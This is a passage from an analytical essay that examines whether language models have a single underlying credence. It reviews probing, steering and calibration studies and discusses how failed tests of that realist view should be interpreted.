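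Miao and Ungar recognize that linear readouts aren't unique, and they add four further analyses. For each quantity, they found the most predictive direction in the activations, removed it, and repeated the process until they had ten directions. In the two-number example, this procedure would find both numbers for both quantities, so the two sets of directions would span the same plane. In the real activations, the average angle between the sets was 76° to 80°, about the same as the 79° between random sets.

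The other three analyses measure shared information more directly:

| Analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest correlation between any combination of the top five accuracy directions and any combination of the top five confidence directions | at most .40, and usually .23 to .36 |
| Share of R² that remains after removing the other quantity's ten directions | 96% to 99% for stated confidence, 72% to 96% for accuracy |
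| R² when predicting one quantity from the other's directions | at most .056 |

The last result is the strongest evidence. In the two-number example, that R² would be at least .81. So the claim of separate subspaces looks largely right for these small models, although the angle Miao and Ungar lead with couldn't have established it.

Kumaran and colleagues report a similar pair of results for Gemma. A probe for the model's verdict on its answer and a probe for how reliably it knows the answer had a cosine similarity of .007. Their stronger evidence is a regression predicting whether Gemma would change its answer. Adding the verdict probe's reading to the reliability estimate, the stated confidence and the verdict raised the AUROC from .919 to .958.

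Separate subspaces for accuracy and stated confidence are consistent with realism. A model with one stable but badly informed credence would show the same pattern, because the confidence subspace would encode that credence while the accuracy subspace encoded information about difficulty. The result is evidence against the more optimistic view that ratings reflect a well-informed credence with minor distortions.

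Miao and Ungar describe the problem as a failure of readout. They use the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steer the model's stated confidence toward it. For Mistral-7B, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 35 percentage points to 3. Because the researchers supply the link between the accuracy information and the stated confidence, the result shows that the information is usable, but not that it represents a confidence that the model fails to express.

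### The reversal under a joint prompt

Miao and Ungar also computed directions a second way, by subtracting the average activation for low values from the average for high values. Under the prompt that asked only for a rating, the cosine similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions rose to +.26 at layer 21. Under the joint prompt, it was negative at every layer and reached −.63 at layer 15. They call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that the model wrongly treats signs of effort as signs of competence.

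The name may be premature. The joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and Miao and Ungar say they always used activations from the end of the prompt, when the model hadn't yet written any reasoning. A difference between averages also reflects whatever varies most between the groups. If the joint prompt led the model to state more confidence on long problems, which it solves less often, problem length alone could make the two directions point opposite ways.

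A realist cares whether the ratings under the two prompts put the problems in the same order. The angle between accuracy and confidence can reverse even when the order stays the same, because the angle also depends on how the prompt changes the rest of the activation.

To find a direction that moves stated confidence, Miao and Ungar put each question to the model under 11 framings. Ten of them added a note, usually an instruction about how confident to be, such as to assign less than 20 to most problems, so the framings weren't paraphrases. For each question, the researchers subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ones. Adding the resulting vector to Llama-3.1-8B raised its mean rating on competition mathematics from 45 to 86, and subtracting it lowered the rating to 18. A vector from mathematics also shifted ratings on trivia and general knowledge, though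 only weakly in Qwen.

Comparing ratings within a question controls for difficulty but not for the notes. On a realist view, a note changes the response function and leaves the credence unchanged, so the vector should mostly contain whatever makes the model report a higher number for the same credence. The vector does affect ratings, but it could do so without involving the credence.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

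A model's later decisions are a better test than accuracy of whether its confidence ratings express something it uses, because accuracy depends on facts outside the model. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model was later shown its answer again and chose either to give it to a fictitious user or to abstain. The models weren't told about this choice until after they had given their ratings.

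Kumaran compared how well a rating predicted the two outcomes:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, the average gap was +.16 for stated confidence and close to zero for token confidence over the answer options. Stated ratings therefore predicted the model's behavior better than they predicted its correctness, and removing a cautionary clause from the abstention prompt didn't change this.

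A realist should expect the gap alone. If one credence drives both the rating and the decision to abstain, the rating will predict that decision better than it predicts correctness, which also depends on facts the model doesn't have. Kumaran makes the same point with a model in which the decision is a threshold on the rating, then looks for a result that this threshold model can't explain. He removed from the ratings everything that token confidence could predict linearly. In the four language models that answered without reasoning, what remained still predicted abstention (median AUROC .64) but not correctness (.49).

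He concludes that ratings partly reflect a readiness to commit that is separate from evidence about the answer. This rules out a simple account in which token confidence captures the whole credence and a rating adds only noise. A realist could still say that the rating and the decision express the credence, and that token confidence captures only part of it. The rest of the credence would then have to be unrelated to the truth. That is awkward for anyone who thinks the model's credence is well informed, but the model could still have only one credence.

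Readiness to commit also resembles what Friedman and Duede call acceptance. Kumaran's experiment can't distinguish acceptance from belief, because it never varied how bad a wrong answer would be.

In Gemma 4 31B, a probe just after the answer predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of .94, though the model had not yet seen the abstention prompt. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROC was only .68. A probe for correctness reached .66 after the answer. The decision probe's readings fell into two clusters, and the smaller one held 15.7% of the trials, close to the model's abstention rate of 15.3%. That looks more like a yes-or-no state than a graded credence. But a probe trained on yes-or-no labels tends to pick out directions that separate the two groups, so one trained on graded ratings would be a fairer test.

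Kumaran also built steering vectors from trials with high and low values of each confidence measure. The vectors for stated and token confidence had a cosine similarity of .35 to .48 in the relevant layers of Gemma 4, and about .80 in Gemma 3. In Gemma 4, he steered along the part of each vector perpendicular to the other, and both parts changed how often the model abstained. The decision to abstain therefore depends on at least two directions, which could represent two different quantities or be partial copies of the same one.

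### Ratings that hardly vary

A simpler cause of many disagreements between probes and ratings is that the ratings are nearly constant. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* tested agreement between three formats for expressing confidence, under rules its authors fixed in advance. The formats were a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. The study covers five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and six sets of 500 questions, three on facts and three on mathematics.

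All three rank correlations fell far short of the required .60. The numerical rating correlated with the labels at .126 and with the choice to answer or pass at −.069, and the labels correlated with the choice at .247. The models stated 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 numerical ratings, but passed on 26.8% of those questions. If p is the probability of being right, answering has an expected score of p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, which is positive whenever p is above two thirds. A model that was 90% sure and maximized its expected score would therefore never pass.

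The ceiling limits how high these correlations could have been. Suppose a single credence determines both reports without noise. Of 100 questions, the model states a confidence of 90 or more on the 88 where its credence is highest, and passes on the 30 where it is lowest. If we ignore differences within each group, the two reports correlate at only .56. A test that required a correlation of .60 would therefore fail even though both reports come from the same credence.

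But the ceiling can't explain a correlation below zero. If both reports rise with one credence, they can correlate negatively only by chance, and here the 95% interval was entirely below zero. However, the figure appears to pool all the models, and each model has its own response functions. If the models that state the highest numbers also pass most often, the pooled correlation could be negative even if the correlation within every model is positive.

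Pooling question sets also affects the comparison between stated confidence and probe readings. Across all the test questions, the two had a rank correlation of .086, which rose to .83 after the researchers recalibrated both measures within each combination of model and question set. Most of that rise reflects differences in difficulty between the sets. Differences between sets also affect the .086, because the probe was trained to predict whether a question's sampled answers disagreed more than the median for its set. This training removed those differences from the probe readings but not from stated confidence. Neither correlation measures how well the two agree on individual questions within one set.

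On factual questions, the classifier that used only the prompt's words usually did as well as this probe did at the first informative layer. At its best layer, however, the probe beat the classifier in all 11 factual cases, by .04 to .13. Choosing the best of 21 layers inflates that advantage somewhat, but the probe probably still uses information beyond the words, at least in deeper layers.

The ceiling also appears in models other than Qwen. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models from several families on 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7% of a model's ratings were 95 or higher, and two models never rated an answer below 50. Each question's average rating across the seven models still correlated at .50 with how easy the question was. Cacioli infers that the models hold information about individual questions that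 their ratings mostly don't reflect.

Results were worse when the prompt format changed to a choice of one of ten labels. Five of the seven models then got fewer than 5% of the questions right, possibly because the prompt referred to "the answer above" when no answer preceded it.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared models' confidence ratings with the probability each model gave to its chosen option. They call this probability internal, but it is a form of token confidence, which comes from the outputs. For 30 models and eight multiple-choice tasks, the average correlation across individual questions was weak, at .135. A system that decides question by question whether to trust an answer needs this kind of agreement. When they first averaged both measures within each combination of model, task and prompt,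 the correlation across combinations was .48.

Ratings that were more spread out tended to agree better with the probabilities. Adding criticism, praise or irrelevant text to the prompt raised the ratings but lowered the agreement. Telling the model to reflect its own probabilities had no significant effect. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, in which many internal states lead to the same number.

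### A shared cause with a blocked readout

If ratings lose information about the model's internal state, changing that state should change the model's other expressions of confidence but barely change the ratings. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) reports this pattern in Qwen3-4B. The paper uses stories that put an object in one of three boxes and rule out one or two of the boxes. The model should say that the object "is" in the remaining box if two are ruled out, and that it "might" be in one of the remaining boxes if only one is. With the same stories, the model can also be tested on saying "I don't know" or giving a rating from 1 to 5.

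When the evidence was insufficient, the model was wrongly certain in 14% of cases with verbal markers, 27% with the option to abstain, and 80% with the rating. The researchers then searched for internal features that produce words such as "might". They used transcoders, which are modules trained to imitate part of a layer with many units that are mostly inactive, so that single units are easier to interpret. They chose 20 units using the verbal format alone and tripled their activity in cases where the model had been wrongly certain:

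| Format | Errors corrected |
|---|---|
| "Is" or "might" | about 32 of 34 |
| Answer or "I don't know" | 30 of 82 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 1 of 241 |

The second row is the kind of cross-format evidence a realist needs, and it comes from an intervention instead of a correlation. The third row is weaker evidence against a shared state than it looks on its own, because in those cases the model gave the rating 5 an average probability of .95. The boost steadily lowered the expected rating, but by too little to change the number the model printed. Researchers should therefore average all the ratings, weighted by their probabilities, where they can, instead of relying on the printed number.

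Mazzaccara and colleagues boosted the units only where the model should have been less certain, so these figures don't show whether the boost would also make it less certain of conclusions that do follow. Uncertainty about a box in a story, which the model can work out from the text, may also differ from uncertainty about a fact it recalls imperfectly.

### Correcting for noise

Even with ratings that use the whole scale, noise lowers the correlation. The formula r_AB = √(r_AA × r_BB), which assumes one shared credence, extends to measures that are only partly related. With r_AA and r_BB written as reliabilities, it becomes

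observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Suppose a probe has a reliability of .5 and a rating has a reliability of .6. Even if one credence causes both and the true correlation is 1, the observed correlation would be only √(.5 × .6), or about .55. An observed correlation of .40 would correspond to a true correlation of .40/.55, or about .73.

The correction also widens the confidence interval. With 100 questions, an observed correlation of .40 has a 95% interval of about .22 to .55. Dividing by .55 gives a range of .40 to 1, which includes both a weak relationship and a perfect one.

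A researcher can estimate the reliability of a rating by asking for it several times with the same prompt, and the reliability of a probe by training it on separate sets of questions and correlating the readings. The repeats shouldn't use different wordings, because the correction for unreliability would then treat disagreement between wordings as noise, when that disagreement is evidence against realism.

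Noise alone can't explain all the low figures. The option probabilities in Zhang and colleagues' study are the same on every run, so their reliability is close to 1. For a perfect common cause to produce a correlation of .135, the ratings would need a reliability of .135², or about .02, which would make them almost pure noise.

Correcting for noise does not fix a ceiling in the ratings. A model that always picks its most likely rating gives the same number each time it is asked the same question, so the rating is perfectly reliable and the correction changes nothing. But if the number is 95 for nearly every question, the ratings have lost most of the information about how confidence differs between questions. The researcher has to check the spread of the ratings separately.

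### When low agreement counts against a single credence

Tran argues that two measures can't both estimate the same confidence if they change differently over the same conversation. After a user's second message, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence tended to fall, while its token confidence often rose. P(True) barely changed when the user merely asked again.

But these are changes in averages, and a realist can attribute them to the response functions, since a new message is also a new prompt. One of Tran's results fits a stable credence. When the model abandoned a correct answer for a user's wrong one, P(True) fell by .85 on average. The model repeated the user's answer but mostly answered no when asked whether it was true.

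Changes in the order of questions are harder to explain away. The clearest test would use the activation at the newline after an answer, which is identical under every format that comes later. A researcher would train one probe there on format A and another on format B, then correlate both probes' readings with both kinds of report on new questions. Here are two invented outcomes:

| Training and test formats | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
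|---|---|---|
| Trained on A, tested on A | .85 | .85 |
| Trained on A, tested on B | .20 | .20 |
| Trained on B, tested on B | .80 | .25 |

In the first outcome, both reports vary and the activation predicts both well, but through different quantities. This is evidence against a single credence if the two reports also correlate with each other less than their reliabilities allow. In the second outcome, even a probe trained on format B can hardly predict the reports in B. Those reports may be saturated or noisy, or may depend on later tokens, so the low agreement shows only a poor readout. Changing the state that the first probe reads can help here. If this also shifts the probabilities behind the reports in B, the two formats share a cause that is not visible in the printed answers.

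## What a failed test would show

A test can fail because the model has no single credence or because the method missed one that exists. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) shows how easily a method can go wrong. Its truth probes for LLaMA 30b, an early open model, failed on negated sentences. The probes were only 53% to 60% accurate on negated scientific facts, even when their training data included the affirmative versions of those facts and 550 labelled negations about companies.

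They also tried a method that needs no labels. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation two values that add up to 1 and are far apart. The probes met both conditions almost perfectly, but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. The probes had learned to detect the word "not", and at the last layer they gave affirmative sentences an average of .968 and negated ones .035, although about half of each kind were true.

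Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that their failed probes leave open whether language models have beliefs, which they consider a largely empirical question. They reject some researchers' argument that a model can't have beliefs because all it does is predict the next token. In their view, this argument confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit and still need beliefs about companies to make it. Similarly, keeping track of what is true may help a model predict text. It also may not help, since in some settings accurate beliefs bring no advantage.

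That is a fair conclusion about belief in general. Realism about a single credence is a more specific claim, so only some failures count against it.

### What each failure supports

| Failure | What it supports | What would decide |
|---|---|---|
| A probe fails under a new wording, but a probe trained on that wording works | The direction differs between the wordings, though the values may agree | Compare the two probes' readings of the same answers |
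| No probe works under the new wording | The information is missing, or the probes can't read it | Try other layers, positions and kinds of probe, and check whether the model's outputs still separate right from wrong answers |
| Probed values agree, but reports differ | The prompt distorts the report, as a realist expects | Swap the state between wordings, which should change nothing, and between questions, which should change the report |
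| Probed values differ, and swapping them moves the reports | The model has a separate credence for each wording | Check that neither wording carries evidence and that the state has the same effect under both |
| Removing the state changes nothing | The model doesn't use the state, or it has copies elsewhere | Remove the state at several positions and layers at once |

If each wording needs its own probe, probes trained on the same correctness labels will classify the same answers as right, even if the model's confidence in those answers differs between wordings. Researchers should therefore compare the probes' readings separately for right answers and for wrong answers.

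When no probe works, the activations may still contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. Herrmann and Levinstein mention a model that stores truth along one direction but reverses it depending on the subject. Suppose high values mean confidence for statements about cities and doubt for statements about numbers. A linear probe trained on an even mix of the two would find nothing along that direction, but a separate probe for each subject would succeed. If token confidence still separates right from wrong answers under the new wording, the information must be in the activations, because the model computes its outputs from them.

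Agreement between probed values supports the realist view, but the probe's training can also produce it. If a researcher trains one probe on several wordings and gives each answer the same label under all of them, the probe learns to ignore whatever differs between the wordings, which could include real differences in confidence. The test should therefore also require the probe to detect a change in confidence that the researcher causes under a single wording, for instance by adding evidence to the prompt.

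If removing a state has no effect even when all its likely copies are removed too, the probe has probably found information that the model doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a person who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle thinks, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, and he doesn't trade on them. This failure rules out one candidate for the credence, but the model could still be using another state.

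### When the values themselves change

The failure most damaging to realism is one in which the internal value changes with the wording and the model's report changes with it. No experiment has shown this for paraphrases, but Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that the value can change greatly between contexts. They trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. Some of the training prompts declared an "opposite day", when the model was supposed to answer falsely. These prompts were meant to keep the probes from simply tracking the answer the model was about to give.

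In the next experiment, the questions followed an existing conversation. In one conversation, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe still ranked answers to general science questions correctly, but on questions about the conversation's topic it scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The model's own answers changed too. It answered 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly without a preceding conversation and none correctly with one, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

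The general questions are a useful control because they show that the probe still worked in a long conversation. But the readings could have changed without a change of belief. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the readings went back and forth with the side it was playing. They moved much less after stories that were plainly fiction. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, which they distinguish from a change in its beliefs. If they are right, the probe measures what the model would assert in its current role, and a realist can say that the credence is represented elsewhere. Lampinen and colleagues also took their readings after the answer was in the text, so they can't tell whether the state behind the readings affects what the model says.

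In a separate experiment, steering along a direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. If a component likewise raises confidence under one wording and lowers it under another, copying it from one to the other could change the reported confidence even if the credence is the same. Before concluding that there are two credences, a researcher has to show that the component affects reports in the same way under both wordings.

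### Which paraphrases are neutral

A model can also change its credence without being incoherent. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model can base its response on everything in the prompt, and on what the prompt leaves out. Some economists made a similar argument about experiments by Tversky and Kahneman, in which people chose differently when the same options were described in different words. The economists suggested that the participants may have learned something from what the experimenters did and didn't say.

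Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a wording should change a credence:

log-odds(new credence) = log-odds(old credence) + ln(P(wording if true) / P(wording if false))

A wording is neutral, and the last term is 0, if people are equally likely to use it whether the claim is true or false. "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the name of the French capital city?" are about as neutral as a pair can be. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" are less neutral, since people tend to ask "Is it true that" when someone has doubted the claim. Suppose the second form is twice as common for false claims as for true ones. A model with a credence of .8, or odds of 4 to 1, should then move to odds of 2 to 1, or .67. The heavy typos and odd word order that Haller and colleagues used might also suggest a careless or joking author.

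The formula also limits which changes in confidence a realist can excuse. A drop from .9 to .4 is justified only if the new wording is 13.5 times as common for false claims as for true ones. In the titanium example, confidence went from 1.00 to 0.00 when only the instruction changed. Even if the model had rounded these figures from .995 and .005, the second instruction would have to be about 40,000 times as common with wrong answers as with right ones to justify the change.

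A general sign of doubt in the wording also cannot change the order of the claims, because it lowers the log-odds of every claim by the same amount. An increasing response function can account for this shift. A wording can reverse the order of two claims only if it is evidence about one of them in particular.

Before running the model, researchers can test whether the wordings are neutral by asking people how likely each version of a claim is to be true, then keeping only the wordings that produce the same judgements. Assigning wordings to questions at random makes them uninformative, but the model has no access to that fact unless it is in the prompt. Researchers could state in the prompt that a program picked the phrasing at random. If the credence still changes, the model is treating an irrelevant detail as evidence.

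### Why a spread of answers is not an imprecise credence

A model with one precise credence can still give a range of answers if its reports are noisy. So answers of .4 under one prompt and .9 under another don't show that the model's credence is the range from .4 to .9. Suppose that the credence is .5 and that each prompt adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of .1. The expected gap between the highest and lowest report is .11 with two prompts, .23 with five and .37 with twenty. The range grows with the number of prompts even though the credence stays at .5.

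*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* describes the same effect in a system built to have imprecise credences. Its lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest that any of its trained modules assigns to an answer, so adding a module can widen the range but not narrow it. The paper therefore compares ranges only between systems with the same number of modules. All the modules receive the same prompt but were fitted to the training data differently, so their spread reflects uncertainty about what the data support rather than the effect of phrasing.

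A defender of imprecise credence needs to show that the range depends on the question and not just on the prompts. After researchers subtract the average effect of each prompt, two separate sets of prompts should give ranges with roughly the same endpoints for the same question. The range should also respond to evidence. The credal system committed to a single answer on 87–92% of questions with the original supporting text, and on 65–71% after the text was corrupted.

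Bets could provide more direct evidence, because they can reveal a range under a single prompt. In the standard theory, someone whose credence ranges from .4 to .9 will pay up to 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true, and will sell such a ticket for 90 cents or more. Between those prices they will do neither. A person with a precise credence of .6 would buy at any price below 60 cents and sell at any price above it. If a model refused both sides of the bet over the same interval however the researcher phrased the offer, scatter alone would not explain the refusals. Researchers would still have to rule out a general reluctance to bet, for instance by offering bets on events with known chances.

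### Weights or one conversation

Even if there is a single credence behind the answers, it could belong to the model, defined by its weights, or to the model as it runs in one conversation. Chalmers favours the second view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that the things we talk to are "quasi-agents" tied to the memory of a particular conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026) in *Where is the Mind?*, he rejects the model itself because it is an abstract object, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too widely between contexts to fit one coherent character.

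Researchers normally put two wordings of a question to a model in separate conversations. If credences belong to conversations, each conversation could have exactly one credence even if the two credences differ, much as two people with the same education can disagree. A value that changes between wordings would then refute the claim that the model's weights have a single credence, but not the claim that each conversation has one.

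Beckmann and Butlin argue that attention, and not just the transcript, carries information from one step of a conversation to the next. They are replying to some philosophers who doubt that a conversation is unified enough to have beliefs, since only the transcript seems to connect its steps. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text, it can draw on 64,000 connections to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. A credence could therefore persist through a conversation without appearing in the text. The evaluation that Kumaran and colleagues found at the newline seems to persist in this way until the model outputs it.

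However, a realist who attributes the credence to the conversation, and lets every rewording start a new conversation with its own value, has conceded that each wording of a question can have a separate credence. The realist can still claim that one value drives every report within a conversation. Researchers can test this by asking a question once, copying the conversation at that point, and requesting a rating in one copy and a bet in the other.

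When a model reasons before it answers, even a claim about its weights has to be about averages across runs. Two runs with different wordings may disagree only because they followed different lines of reasoning, as runs with the same wording did in Smolin and Wilder's experiment. A fair test compares many runs with one wording to many runs with the other.

### What failure means for each position

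A failed test would most weaken a realist view that requires an internal representation if the represented confidence changed under neutral rewordings and swapping the internal values between wordings changed the reported confidence to match. It would weaken the view much less if the direction that encodes confidence changed, or if the model held copies of the state. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have no representation that meets their standards. They think attributing beliefs to models would then be unhelpful, or at least much less helpful.

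Interpretationists can accept any internal result, but they would have no reason to attribute a single credence to the model if its reports and decisions changed order with every neutral rewording, because no single credence would predict them well.

If the test finds no single value behind the model's reported confidence, the model might still have an imprecise credence, which is a range of values instead of one number. The failed test supports that view only if the reported values stay inside a stable range. If new prompts keep producing values outside it, the range explains no more than a list of the reports would.

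A sceptic about model credences expects the tests to fail, but most failures wouldn't establish scepticism. If the model's internal values differed between wordings and drove its reports, that would support the view that it has several credences rather than none. The best evidence for scepticism would be a long search that found no state with a consistent effect on confidence, using methods that did find such states in models where researchers had deliberately built them. Even a successful test need not convince a sceptic. Smolin and Wilder grant that someone could accept all their results and still deny that the model has beliefs.

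### Whether realism can explain away any failure

A critic may object that no failed test could count against realism, because a realist can explain away each failure. The realist can say that a probe failed because the direction moved, that reports disagree because the response functions differ, that a swap moved the report because the wording carried evidence, or that removing the state did nothing because there is a copy. Herrmann and Levinstein add to this flexibility by letting uniformity depend on the methods available. For example, probes work better at later layers as sentences become logically more complex, perhaps because a model has to judge "A" and "B" before it can judge "A and B". If researchers had a theory of which layer to use for each sentence, they could count the representation as uniform even though it appeared at different layers. That is reasonable, but it means that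 a better method could always overturn a failure.

Researchers can answer this objection by fixing their choices before the test. Smolin and Wilder did this for outputs by allowing only simple increasing response functions. For internal tests, researchers can choose the layer, position and probe using one set of questions and wordings, then keep them unchanged for new ones. They can also announce thresholds in advance. For example, realism might fail if swaps between wordings shift a report by more than half of the difference between the reports, and pass if they shift it by less than a fifth. If swaps between questions have little effect, the test supports neither side.

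An explanation added after a failed test should also predict something new. For example, if a realist says that a copy of the state preserved the report, removing that copy as well should change the report. If the realist says instead that the wording carried evidence, telling the model that the phrasing was random should remove the wording's effect.

Realists who can accommodate a failed test more easily also gain less support from a successful one. Suppose that a strict realist gives a test an 80% chance of passing, while a rival gives it 20%. A pass multiplies the odds of realism against the rival by 4, and a failure multiplies them by 0.25. A more flexible realist might give the test only a 50% chance of passing. A failure then lowers the odds less, multiplying them by 0.625 instead of 0.25, but a pass also raises them less, multiplying them by 2.5 instead of 4.

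### If every test succeeded

The state could still track familiarity even if one direction works across wordings, each question keeps its value when reworded, swaps behave as realism predicts, and probed and expressed confidence agree. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that can coincide with truth on a set of test questions, such as being both true and commonly believed, or being either true or asserted in textbooks. A probe for one of these properties would do well on the usual datasets, and the model's expressed confidence might depend on the same property.

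Changing the proposed answer while keeping the question fixed rules out familiarity with the question as an explanation, but not familiarity with the question and answer together. "Ti" appears with "titanium" in far more texts than with "tin". A state that tracked how often the terms occur together would therefore be high for "titanium" and low for "tin", as a credence should be.

Widespread misconceptions separate familiarity from credence better, because they are familiar but false. The test would have to use misconceptions the model rejects, since it may have high credence in the others. If the state's value is low for these misconceptions and high for obscure facts the model knows, familiarity is a poor explanation of that value.

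Another kind of material comes from Levinstein and Herrmann, who propose it for training probes on uncertain statements. A prompt describes an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, from which someone draws a ball at random. The statement "The ball drawn is purple" has a probability of .4. Swapping the two numbers raises it to .6 without adding or removing a word, so the two prompts should be almost equally familiar, and a surface baseline that counts words can't distinguish them. Researchers can also reword the description, say as ten balls of which four are purple and the rest yellow, and check that the value stays at .4.

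If a probe trained on recalled facts correctly ordered urns by the chances stated in the prompt, and swapping the component it reads changed the model's reports accordingly, familiarity would be an unlikely explanation. A failure would be less informative, because the model may represent those chances separately from its confidence in the facts it recalls.
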